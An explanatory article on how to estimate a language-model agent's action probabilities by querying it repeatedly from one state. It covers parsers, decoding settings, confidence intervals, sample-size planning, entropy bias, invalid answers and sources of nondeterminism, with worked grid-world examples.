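# Estimating a language-model agent's policy by sampling it repeatedly from a fixed state

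## What a policy is and how a language-model agent comes to have one

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, and researchers now also use it for language-model agents. In such an agent, a large language model receives a written description of a situation and produces text, which a program turns into an action such as a move in a game or a click on a web page. The text does not list the probability of each action, so anyone who wants to know how likely the agent is to turn left at a certain junction has to estimate it.

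A simple way to estimate an agent's policy is to query the agent many times from the same state and count its moves. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) sent each model the same position in a two-player signalling game 100 times and tallied the answers. We call this procedure fixed-state sampling and the resulting move frequencies the sampled policy. Saying what the counts estimate is harder than collecting them, because a language-model agent has a policy only indirectly.

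### States, actions and policies on a small grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the goal in the top-right cell. It can move UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Each cell is a state (more exactly an environment state, the situation in the game itself), and each move is an action. Together with a rule for which state follows each action and a reward for reaching the goal, these states and actions form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on the route that led there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used the same four moves on larger grids, 7 to 15 cells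 a side and most of them with inner walls, to study how a language model steers towards a goal.

On the small grid, a policy gives each cell four probabilities, one for each move, that add up to 1. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a | s). A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single move in each cell, so it is a map from cells to moves. A stochastic policy can spread the probability over several moves. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. Either kind of policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state.

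In the start cell, UP and RIGHT are equally good because both lie on a shortest route, so there is more than one optimal policy. Arghal and colleagues use as their standard the one that divides the probability evenly among the optimal moves, which here gives UP and RIGHT one half each and the other moves zero.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run. Under the evenly divided optimal policy, the run RIGHT, UP, UP, RIGHT has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/8. The last factor is 1 because the agent has reached the top row, where RIGHT is the only optimal action. This policy can produce all six shortest routes from start to goal, but a single run shows only one of them.

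### Networks that output probabilities and agents that output text

For many programs trained by reinforcement learning, nobody has to estimate the policy at all. The last layer of the network computes a score z for each available action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

π(a | s) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b), with the sum running over all available actions b.

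One pass through the network gives the four numbers for a cell. A language model can have such a layer too. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) describes one that sits on top of the model's encoding of the history and covers only the actions available in the current environment. Some game-playing networks output estimates of future reward instead, and their policies are just as easy to read. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a deep Q-network of this kind as a baseline for the game Snake. It has one output per move, and during play the program picks the move with the largest estimate.

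Hayler and colleagues compare two designs for language-model agents. Their "code agents" write a whole strategy as a program, which a researcher can read. Their "text agents" receive a position and return one action, so their policy is only implicit. Hayler and colleagues describe the behaviour of text agents as harder to interpret or modify, and slower and more expensive to evaluate, because every action requires a call to the model. Fixed-state sampling is a method for text agents.

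### From cell to move

Between the cell and the move lie several steps, and chance enters in the middle of them.

First a program writes the state down as a prompt. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. Their prompt gives the start (position 0), the goal (a frisbee at position 15), the holes (5, 7, 11 and 12), the effect of each move, and the probability that the intended move succeeds (0.33), with the agent otherwise drifting sideways. It ends with the current position and a request to answer with only the name of an action. The decision state is everything the model receives at this point, including the instructions, the description of the state and any history. This agent is memoryless, so only the description of the cell changes from step to step.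 Other agents' prompts also include past moves, so one cell can belong to many decision states.

The model then generates text piece by piece. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score w, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the program draws one token and appends it, and the cycle starts again. A setting named temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) gives the formula, in which T is the temperature:

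P(i) = e^(w(i)/T) / Σ e^(w(j)/T).

Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability. The first token's probability is 0.73 at temperature T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and 0.62 at T = 2, and it approaches 1 as T approaches zero. "Temperature zero" means always taking the most probable token, which is also called greedy decoding.

Many agents write a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through the situation, before they answer. The prompt used by Dilkes and colleagues requires a tagged observation, thought, plan and action, in that order. The model's answer depends on the text before it, including the trace, so the trace changes the probabilities of the possible actions. *ReflAct* (2025) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household game, in which the task was to heat an apple and put it in the bin. Without a written thought, the agent gave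 a high probability to heating and some probability to putting and going. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on the suitable action, while wrong or conflicting thoughts moved it to unsuitable ones.

The agent's probability of a move is an average over all the traces it might write. Suppose 60 per cent of traces on the small grid end in a plan to go right, and the agent answers RIGHT with probability 0.98 after such a trace and 0.05 after any other. The probability of RIGHT is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.61. An observer who measures the probability after a single trace will get 0.98 or 0.05, not 0.61. For much the same reason, Arghal and colleagues counted moves instead of using the probability of the answer token, which converges to 1 once the model has finished its reasoning.

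Finally, the parser, a rule or program, maps the finished text to a move or marks it as invalid. In the Snake and Frozen Lake agents, it takes the text inside the first pair of action tags and looks it up in a list of moves. The game advances only after this step. In the formal model of an agent in *CAPO* (2026), the environment likewise takes one step per complete action, however many tokens (units of text) the model generated to produce it. A policy, as the term is used here, is about actions rather than tokens.

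### The induced policy

With these parts in place the agent's policy has an exact definition. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write φ for the function that turns a history into a prompt, q for the model's distribution over texts given a prompt, and ψ for the parser. The probability of action a is then the probability that a text drawn from q is one that ψ maps to a. Written as a sum, with x for the prompt:

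π(a | x) = Σ q(y | x), over all texts y for which ψ(y) = a.

Under the induced policy, the probability of a move is the total probability of all the texts that the parser maps to that move.

Suppose an agent in the start cell of the small grid answers without a reasoning trace, and its model can give only four answers: "UP" with probability 0.40, "RIGHT" with 0.30, "I move one cell to the right" with 0.25 and "north-east" with 0.05. A lenient parser, which looks for the name of a move anywhere in the text, reads the second and third answers as RIGHT and finds no move in the fourth. RIGHT then has probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, UP has 0.40, and invalid answers have 0.05. RIGHT is therefore the most probable move, even though "UP" is the most probable text.

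The other parts of the agent matter as much as the model. The table holds the prompt and the model's four probabilities fixed and varies only those other parts. The last row also assumes that the four answers begin with different tokens, so greedy decoding selects "UP" at the first token.

| Parser and settings | RIGHT | UP | DOWN | LEFT | invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient parser | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
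| Strict parser, accepts only a bare move name | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lenient parser, new query after an invalid answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient parser, random move after an invalid answer | 0.5625 | 0.4125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Lenient parser, temperature zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict parser reverses the order of the two most likely moves. The random fallback gives a small probability to DOWN and LEFT, which the model never wrote. These are plausible engineering choices. Chattopadhayay and Halder name a default action and a retry as the typical remedies for malformed output. The example does not address the harder question of how a parser should treat truly ambiguous answers.

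The sum has too many terms to compute for a real agent. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different texts of just 20 tokens, and a reasoning trace may be thousands of tokens long. However, each query draws one text from q, and the parser turns that text into one move, so each query is also one draw from the induced policy. If n independent queries from the same decision state yield RIGHT k times, then k/n estimates π(RIGHT | x), and the estimate becomes more precise as n grows. The sampled policy is therefore a statistical estimate of the induced policy.

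### A deterministic and a stochastic formulation

Two published frameworks spell out the same chain for different purposes.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove things about an agent, for instance an upper limit on its chance of falling into a hole. They split it into a state encoder I, which writes the prompt, the language model f, and an action parser O, and define

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

This policy is deterministic because they fix the random seed, the number that determines the computer's supposedly random draws, so the same prompt always returns the same text. If the parser finds no valid action, it returns a default action or raises an error. Their tool begins at the start state, queries the agent for an action, adds only the states that can follow from that action, and continues until it finds no new states. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such systems,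 then calculates the risk.

Fixing the seed selects one draw from the distribution in every state and keeps that draw, but the distribution is still there. On the small grid, one seed could yield an agent that always goes right from the start cell, and another seed an agent that always goes up, both from the same induced policy. The proof then holds only for the agent with the chosen seed. Gross and colleagues say that the method covers only deterministic agents. Access to next-token probabilities might have let them check stochastic agents, but the software they used to run the models did not provide it.

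The framework of Dilkes and colleagues includes the randomness of generation. Their "Language Agent Policy" has four components: a language model, a generation configuration (temperature and similar settings), a prompt template and a parser. The template turns the observation into a prompt, the model samples a completion under its configuration, and the parser extracts either a valid action or the symbol ⊥, which marks uninterpretable text. This process defines a probability π(a | o) for each action a given an observation o. When the parser returns ⊥, a recovery rule determines what happens, and in their two games the rule was to make no move. For memoryless play on a fully visible board, this policy is the same as the induced policy, and the formula of Gross and colleagues is the special case in which f is deterministic.

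The frameworks differ on what counts as part of the agent. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) treats the parser as part of the environment, beyond the agent's control, and makes the agent responsible for writing text that the parser can interpret. This makes sense for someone who is training a model and can't change the game. The choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the moves, but leaving the parser out of the agent's description makes it easy to forget that the parser helped produce them. Here, "agent" therefore means the language model together with its prompt, decoding settings and parser.

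### What single games, win rates and explanations leave out

Researchers can watch an agent play, count its wins, and read its reasoning. These methods provide useful evidence and take fewer resources than querying the agent a hundred times per position, but none of them reveals its policy.

When an agent plays a game once, each decision is a single draw from its policy. If the induced policy is 0.55 for RIGHT and 0.40 for UP, a recording will often show UP, and that move will look as deliberate as RIGHT would have. *ARIES* (2025), which uses a language model to choose the next operation on a graph of partial solutions, reports high variability in the chosen action over several calls from the same state. It therefore queries the model several times at each step and takes the most frequent proposal. This uses fixed-state sampling to improve the agent's choices. It also changes the policy,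 because taking a majority vote gives a more concentrated distribution over actions than querying once.

Win rates average over decisions as well as over draws. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared action sequences on ALFWorld and found that agents with similar success rates can take different routes. On one task, all eleven models in a comparison succeeded, some by a short path and some by a longer one. Failure rates are no more specific. In the Frozen Lake test by Gross and colleagues, four of five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 or more, against 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a Mistral model, had a risk of exactly 0, but it could never reach the goal, which is six moves from the start, because the tool found only four reachable states for it. The figures fit an agent that answers UP in every cell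 of the top row and so never leaves that row. Distinguishing it from a cautious agent required looking at its moves cell by cell.

Counting an agent's actions from a fixed state can help locate a faulty decision, as the signalling game of Hayler and colleagues shows. In "Cat & Dog" the first player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. She can end the game for a joint reward of 1, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner Bob sees the animal too, or switch a light on or off as a free signal. Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline for 0.5. Without a prior agreement about what the light means, the best strategy is to remove the wall for a guaranteed net reward of 5. If a pair of agents averages about zero over many games with cats and dogs in equal number, Alice's signal may carry no information, or Bob may be guessing without using the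 information it carries. Fixed-state sampling distinguishes these cases by showing Alice the cat 100 times and then the dog 100 times. The Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max models turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not have learned anything from their signal.

An agent's explanations are no guide to how often it would make a given move across a hundred runs, though they are the most tempting substitute for sampling because the agent already provides them. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that "light on" usually maps to the cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite mapping the natural convention. Each trace gives a reason for one move in one run. Hayler and colleagues tested whether such statements reflected a stable convention by telling each agent that its partner was an identical copy of itself. An agent with a settled idea of the natural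 signal could then have earned the full 10. GPT-5.2 instead turned the light on for both animals in nearly every case, so its signal rarely distinguished the cat from the dog. The traces may well have influenced the moves that followed them, as the ALFWorld example suggests they would.

### Whose policy it is

Reporting such a result as a fact about the model, as in "GPT-5.2 prefers to remove the wall", is open to a serious objection, because the model alone has no policy over moves. It has a distribution over texts for every possible prompt, and it produces moves only when someone adds a prompt, decoding settings and a parser.

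*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), defines a policy as a map from histories to distributions over actions, then adds that for language-model agents the policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters. This shorthand is harmless for training, where the parameters are usually the only thing that changes. Even Dilkes and colleagues, who include all four components in their definition, adjust only the parameters. But the shorthand is wrong as a description of what the counts measure, because the rest of the agent also affects them. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) includes the prompt in its notation, π(a | s, P), where P can contain system instructions, memories and reasoning. Fujikawa and colleagues treat every agent as a model paired with a harness, the surrounding program that manages history,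 planning and reasoning. Gross and colleagues specify that they verify the model's policy "in combination with" the encoder and the parser. One of their agents passed a check that it never ran out of fuel in a taxi game, but two of its answers contained no valid action, so the fallback rule chose those actions instead of the model.

The evidence that the prompt matters is strong. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases under the original prompt, but in only about 5 per cent after Hayler and colleagues added the instruction about the identical copy. That instruction may change the problem as well as the wording, since a copy might share the model's conventions. In a second test, however, they renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light" and kept every payoff the same, and GPT models removed the wall more often. Settings matter too. Dilkes and colleagues list one 72-billion-parameter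 model as two separate agents that differ only in their maximum answer length, which is 200 tokens for one and 4,096 for the other.

Some claims about models are still possible despite this objection. If many models share the same prompt, configuration and parser, as 100 did in the main experiment of Fujikawa and colleagues, then a difference between two of them comes from the models, at least under that harness. Finding out whether the difference would hold under another harness requires changing the harness and counting again.

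The counts support the stateme‌nt "With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 as Alice removed the wall in about 75 per cent of answers", but not the broader "GPT-5.2 prefers to reveal". Even the narrower statement is adequate only if the same document gives the full prompt, the model version, the temperature, the token limit and the treatment of invalid answers. A reader who lacks any of these cannot rebuild the agent, and so cannot check its policy.

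## How to sample from a fixed state, and how many samples are enough

Fixed-state sampling estimates a policy by counting how often the agent chooses each action. Most of the effort goes into ensuring that every call draws from the same distribution and that no call affects another. For a grid or a board game, the procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose the states. In a small game, take all of them. In a larger one, write down a selection rule before looking at any answers.
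2. Write out the complete prompt for each state, including system instructions and any history, and save it. Remove anything that changes by itself, such as today's date.
3. Request the model by its dated version name, not by an alias such as "latest", and set the temperature, the maximum answer length and any limits on the token draw explicitly.
4. Make n calls per state, each in a fresh context, with the states in random order. A single conversation that asks for a hundred moves is no substitute, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.
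5. Save every text with the time of the call, and run the parser on the saved texts.
6. Record an invalid answer as an outcome of its own.
7. Count the outcomes for each state.
8. Report each move's frequency with an interval, along with n and the number of invalid answers.

Saving the texts costs almost nothing and lets a researcher change the parser later without paying for new calls. The number of samples, n, varies widely in practice. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, made 1,024 independent calls with one short prompt, which asked a security agent to pick one of four servers to inspect. Whether that is more than needed or barely enough depends on what the counts are for.

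### From counts to an interval

Take one move, say UP, and let p be its probability under the induced policy. Let X be 1 if a call returns UP and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of X is p. Its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p), because X² equals X. The estimate p̂ = k/n is the average of n such variables, so its expected value is p. If the calls are independent, their variances add, and the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

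SE(p̂) = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose 100 calls from one cell give UP 62 times, RIGHT 28 times, LEFT 10 times and DOWN never. The standard error for UP, with p̂ in place of the unknown p, is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.049. The textbook 95 per cent interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.52 to 0.72. For DOWN, the same formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which is wrong because 100 calls cannot establish that the agent never goes down.

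The trouble comes from putting p̂ in place of p inside the standard error. The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of every value of p for which the observed frequency lies within z standard errors, with the standard error computed from that same p. Here z is 1.96 for 95 per cent. Squaring the condition |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

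[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Move | Count | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 62 | 0.525 to 0.715 | 0.522 to 0.709 |
| RIGHT | 28 | 0.192 to 0.368 | 0.201 to 0.375 |
| LEFT | 10 | 0.041 to 0.159 | 0.055 to 0.174 |
| DOWN | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.037 |

The bound for DOWN can also be derived directly. If DOWN has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in 100 independent calls is (1 − p)^100, which falls to about 5 per cent at p = 0.03. An agent that never went down in 100 calls may therefore still do so about 3 per cent of the time. For n calls the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The Wilson bound is a little higher, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 per cent for error on each side.

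In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small datasets with known success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95 per cent textbook interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time at n = 100, and less often on smaller samples. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For k hits in n calls, the Bayesian interval is the middle 95 per cent of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and its upper end for DOWN is 0.036.

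The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, is also unreliable for small samples. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the plain bootstrap interval contained the true value 69 per cent of the time at n = 15 and 91 per cent at n = 100, while the Wilson interval stayed close to 95 per cent throughout. The bootstrap falls short because it can only redraw answers already in the sample, so if a hundred answers contain no DOWN, no resample will contain one.

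These simulations concern benchmark questions that a model gets right or wrong, but the same mathematics applies to an agent's moves. The assumption that every trial has the same probability of success fits moves even better, because it is true of repeated calls from a single state but usually not of different benchmark questions.

Comparing two moves in the same state requires a different formula, because a call that returns UP cannot also return RIGHT. The variance of the difference between their frequencies is [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²]/n. Here UP's frequency is 0.34 higher than RIGHT's, with a standard error of 0.089. The interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.51, so UP is clearly the more probable move. A whole grid of 142 states with four moves each has 568 intervals, and a researcher should expect about 28 of them to miss the true value even if every assumption holds.

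### What precision costs

Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to a desired margin m and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/m².

The worst case is p = 0.5. A margin of 0.05 then needs 385 calls for each state.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. The agent can stand on 39 cells, but there are 142 states because each state also includes whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open. At 385 calls per state, sampling the policy for the whole grid takes 54,670 calls.

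| Margin at p = 0.5 | Calls per state | Calls for 142 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97 | 13,774 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 54,670 |
| 0.025 | 1,537 | 218,254 |

Okcu and colleagues did not sample repeatedly from fixed states, and their questions didn't require it. They recorded 200 games with 3,194 decisions, which is about 22 per state if the visits had been evenly spread. At p = 0.5, 22 samples give a margin of error of about 0.21. Visits in real games concentrate on common routes, so many states will have had far fewer.

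Sampling every state equally often wastes calls, though. A state in which the agent picks one move 95 per cent of the time needs only 73 calls for the same margin of 0.05. Suppose a pilot of 20 calls per state suggests that 100 of the 142 states are like this and that the other 42 are close to evenly split. The second stage then takes 100 × 73 + 42 × 385 = 23,470 calls. Adding the pilot's 2,840 calls brings the total to 26,310, less than half the 54,670 needed to sample every state 385 times.

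The pilot estimate can be wrong. Twenty identical answers are compatible with a true probability as low as 0.86, and at 0.86 the margin from 73 calls is 0.08 rather than 0.05. Researchers should also fix the number of second-stage calls for each state before that stage begins, because someone who keeps sampling a state until UP pulls ahead, and then stops, will overstate the probability of UP.

When the goal is to estimate a single figure averaged over states, such as the share of optimal moves, each state gets a weight w, for instance how often the agent visits it. The variance of the average is the sum of w²p(1 − p)/n over the states, where p is the probability of an optimal move in a state and n is the number of calls made there. For a fixed total number of calls, the variance is smallest when n is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), because one more call would then reduce it equally in every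 state. This allocation favors states that are both often visited and uncertain. An investigator looking for rare disasters wants almost the opposite, since the agent may behave worst in states it rarely visits.

### Why few samples make an agent look too decided

Researchers often summarize a sampled policy by its entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 for an agent that always makes the same move and ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for one that picks evenly among four. Unlike the frequencies, the entropy of a sample is biased. For example, with one call per state it is always zero, whatever the policy.

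The size of the bias follows from a short expansion. Each move contributes f(p) = −p ln p, whose second derivative is −1/p. The estimate p̂ scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, so on average f(p̂) falls short of f(p) by about half the variance times 1/p, which is (1 − p)/2n. Summing 1 − p over K moves gives K − 1. The entropy is therefore too low by roughly

(K − 1)/2n nats.

Entropy computed from sample counts is too low on average by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats, where K is the number of moves the agent might make and n is the number of samples. For four moves, that is 0.015 at n = 100 and 0.15 at n = 10, though the formula is only rough at n = 10. A common correction adds this amount back. The counts 62, 28, 10 and 0 give an entropy of 0.88, which the correction raises to 0.89 if K = 3. But K should be 4 if the agent might ever choose DOWN, and we can't tell whether it would from a count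 of 0.

By contrast, the estimated distance from a reference policy tends to be too high, because even when an agent's policy matches the reference exactly, a finite sample of its moves almost never does. For example, if the agent and the reference both split evenly between two moves, the true Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0, but the estimate from a single observed move is 0.31 bits. This measure ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap.

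Having few samples per state can distort published results. Arghal and colleagues ran ten games on each grid, pooled the moves by cell, and averaged entropy and divergence over every cell the agent had visited, so a cell with one visit counted as much as a cell with ten. Both measures rose as grids got larger and walls got denser. Larger grids probably have fewer visits per cell, which lowers the estimated entropy and raises the estimated divergence. The rise in divergence with size may therefore be partly an artefact, but the rise in entropy is not, since it goes against the bias. Denser walls have the opposite effect because they funnel every game through the same cells. The extra visits per cell could explain some of the rise in entropy, but not the rise in divergence. The share of optimal moves is a plain average without this bias, and it fell with both size and density, so the conclusion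 that the agent does worse on harder grids looks safe, though the exact entropy and divergence values are less reliable.

### Temperature and limits on the draw

The induced policy depends on several settings, most obviously temperature. Suppose an agent writes no reasoning trace and answers with a single token, choosing among three options with probabilities 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02. No rule this simple applies when the agent writes a reasoning trace, because temperature acts on every token of the trace.

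Two further settings, top-k and top-p, are easier to overlook. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens before each draw, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the one-token agent at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps UP and RIGHT but removes LEFT. LEFT is then never sampled, so no number of calls will reveal that the model gave it a probability of 10 per cent. Default settings can be restrictive. For the Qwen3 models, Gu and colleagues used the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20.

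The right sampling settings depend on the question. A study of what a deployed agent does should use the deployed settings, while a study of the model's unmodified distribution should use a temperature of 1 with both limits off. Very high temperatures mostly break the output, which makes them a poor way to expose hidden alternatives. When Gu and colleagues raised the temperature to between 2.5 and 10, the models often failed to put their answer in the required box, so the parser could not read it.

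### Invalid answers

Suppose the 100 valid answers came from 120 calls, and the other 20 calls returned no readable move. UP then has a frequency of 0.62 among valid answers and 0.52 among all calls. The 0.62 figure is right for an agent whose program repeats the unchanged query until it gets a valid answer, because this divides each move's probability by the total probability of valid answers. The 0.52 figure is right if the agent loses its turn after a failed answer. If the program adds an error message when it repeats the query, the new prompt creates a new decision state, whose policy needs to be sampled separately.

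Dropping invalid answers is riskier when the chance of failure depends on the move the agent would have chosen. Answers often fail because the reasoning trace hits the length limit. If traces that end in LEFT tend to be the longest, the limit removes LEFT more often than the other moves, and the valid answers understate how often the agent chooses it. Timeouts can cause the same bias. A researcher can bound the error by considering the extreme cases. If all 20 failures became UP under a longer limit, UP would have 82 of 120 answers, or 0.68. If none did, it would have 62 of 120, or 0.52. That range is nearly as wide as the Wilson interval, so the money would be better spent on raising the length limit and sampling again, provided the agent will run with the longer limit.

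### Calls that are not independent

The formulas all assume n independent draws. Caching can violate this assumption, because some software stores the answer to a request and returns it when an identical request arrives, and fixed-state sampling sends the same request every time. If a cache makes each answer appear four times, 100 calls contain only 25 draws, and the true standard error is twice the reported one. Repeated answers are easy to detect in long texts, because two separately sampled reasoning traces of several hundred words should almost never match word for word at an ordinary temperature.

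Reusing a random seed can cause the same fault. A researcher who makes 100 calls with seed 42, to make the results reproducible, may get 100 copies of one sample. Each call needs a different seed or no seed at all.

Code that the agent runs can also cause repeated samples. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a random value. The code usually set no seed, and its environment apparently started from the same random state every time, so otherwise separate calls kept returning the same values. Telling the models to seed from the clock helped those that followed the instruction, though calls made at almost the same moment could still produce related values.

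A change of model halfway through is harder to notice. Providers can replace a model without changing its name, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work that compared repeated outputs to detect when a provider had substituted a cheaper or less precise version. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but the precautions take little effort. Random ordering of states keeps an update from looking like a difference between states, and the saved times make it possible to compare early calls with late ones. Suppose 38 of the 62 UPs came in the first 50 calls and 24 in the last 50. The difference is 0.28, its standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/50 + 0.48 × 0.52/50) = 0.093, and the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.46. A gap that large would be a good reason to distrust the pooled figure, even if the version name had not changed.

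### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated calls at temperature zero often return different texts on ordinary servers, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times, according to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

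Rounding can make a model respond differently to the same input. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same computation on the same inputs gives the same result every time, so the common explanation, that a graphics chip's parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together as a batch. The size of the batch affects the order of the additions, and it depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything afterwards may differ.

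Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because a seed controls the random draw of tokens but not differences in the arithmetic between runs (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Prompt caching can also cause variation, even when the server isn't busy. Most serving software saves time by reusing its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt it has already processed. The cache stores no answers, so every call is still a fresh draw, but reuse changes the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect with 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token, but turning reuse on changed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers in 37 per cent of tasks at 16-bit precision and 83 per cent at 4-bit. Fixed-state sampling repeats the entire prompt, so the first of 100 calls may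 have to process it from scratch while the other 99 reuse it, which could make the first answer differ from the rest.

How much this variation affects the moves depends on the agent. A parser that looked only for Feynman's name would count eighty different essays about him as one action. An agent that answers with one word will change its move only where the top two moves are nearly tied. Agents that reason at length are more affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can grow into a different chain of thought. If 100 calls at temperature zero give UP 97 times and RIGHT 3 times, the 3 per cent describes how that server behaved during that hour, not a probability in the model's distribution. A Wilson interval around it has no clear meaning, because another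 hour's traffic could produce a different split.

At higher temperatures, rounding noise hardly matters for counting moves. Fu and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times on four types of chip, batched with different requests each time, and recorded the token probabilities. About 90 per cent of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 per cent, and about 1 per cent moved by as much as 5 per cent. Nearly all the movement was in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because a small change in a logit changes the softmax probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. A logit shift of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.025, but one of 0.99 by only 0.001. Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect on generated text is likely to be non-negligible above temperature zero too. That is true for any single text, but an experimenter who counts moves is already averaging over random draws. If the rounding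 noise differs independently from call to call, the count estimates the average probability with the usual standard error. The noise would do harm only if it shifted the probability in the same direction in all the calls, for example because they all ran on one night when the servers were quiet.

Inference can be made deterministic, but it runs slower. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts by using routines that add in the same order for any batch size, but a test load that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the serving program SGLang, with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. This mode accepts a separate seed for each request, so every draw in a run at temperature 0.7 can be repeated. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request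 that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 per cent, and suggests that such slowdowns are why the technique is largely confined to debugging and verification. Determinism is necessary for proving properties of an agent with a fixed seed, as Gross and colleagues did, but not for estimating a policy by sampling, where the compute is better spent on more calls.

### Rare moves

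Counting how often each move appears fails for moves that are improbable but decisive, such as stepping into a hole. A move with probability 0.001 will be missing from a sample of 100 calls about 90 per cent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 calls to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. Measuring its probability takes far more calls. For a move with probability p sampled over n calls, the standard error relative to p is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10 per cent requires around 100 sightings, or 100,000 calls from one state. Yet in a game with 50 such decisions, the agent has a nearly 5 per cent chance of making the move at least once.

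Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) say in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that estimating the probability of an event takes around a million samples when that probability is 10⁻⁵. They propose instead to interrupt the texts while the model is still writing them and focus the remaining effort where the event looks more likely.

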